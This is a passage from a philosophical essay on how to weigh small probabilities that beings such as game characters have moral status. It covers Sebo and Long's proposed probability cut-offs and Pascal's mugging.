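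Once we give a being some consideration, we still have to decide how to treat it. One approach is to treat any non-negligible risk of harm as if the harm were certain. Another is to multiply the harm by its probability, so that a being with a 10% chance of mattering gets a tenth of the weight. Sebo and Long also note that the chance of harm can be smaller than the chance of moral status. If a being has a one-in-forty chance of mattering, and an act has a one-in-forty chance of harming it if it matters, the overall risk is one in 1,600. Under their cut-off, we may ignore a risk that small. But killing is almost certain to harm any victim who wants to live, so the man in the city can't reduce the risk this way.

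A critic will object that if small chances count, the smallest ones may outweigh everything else. Nobody can be certain that a scripted guard feels nothing. Suppose each guard has a one-in-a-billion chance of mattering as much as a person, and the world's computers run a trillion of them. In expectation, the guards matter as much as a thousand people, so we might have to put their comfort ahead of saving a village from starvation.

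Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A man demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to torture an enormous number of people if you refuse. If you tell him that he almost certainly can't do this, he can name a bigger number. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* points out that Pascal's mugging comes in degrees, so we can't escape the problem just by calling some cases silly.

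Multiplying by the probability doesn't help, since that is how the guards came to outweigh the village. Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off does help, but it's hard to say where the cut-off should be. Sebo and Long report that philosophers have usually put it between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion. A cut-off can also give absurd results if we apply it to one act at a time. Suppose each character in a game separately has a one-in-2,000 chance of being a person. With a cut-off of one in a thousand, a player could ignore the risk every time he killed one. But if he killed 10,000 of them, he would be more than 99% likely to have killed at least one person, and the expected number would be five. So he has to apply the cut-off to everything he plans to do, not to each killing separately.

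Sebo and Long accept that treating objects as if they had feelings can require sacrifices. They reply that we can ignore probabilities below a cut-off, give less weight to beings that are less likely to have minds, look for policies that benefit everyone and still take reasonable care of ourselves. Anyone who has to divide food or electricity between people and a trillion beings that might have minds will want a more exact answer. The man in the city doesn't need one, because he can leave every stranger he meets alive without taking anything from anybody else, and the chance that they are people is far higher than one in a billion.
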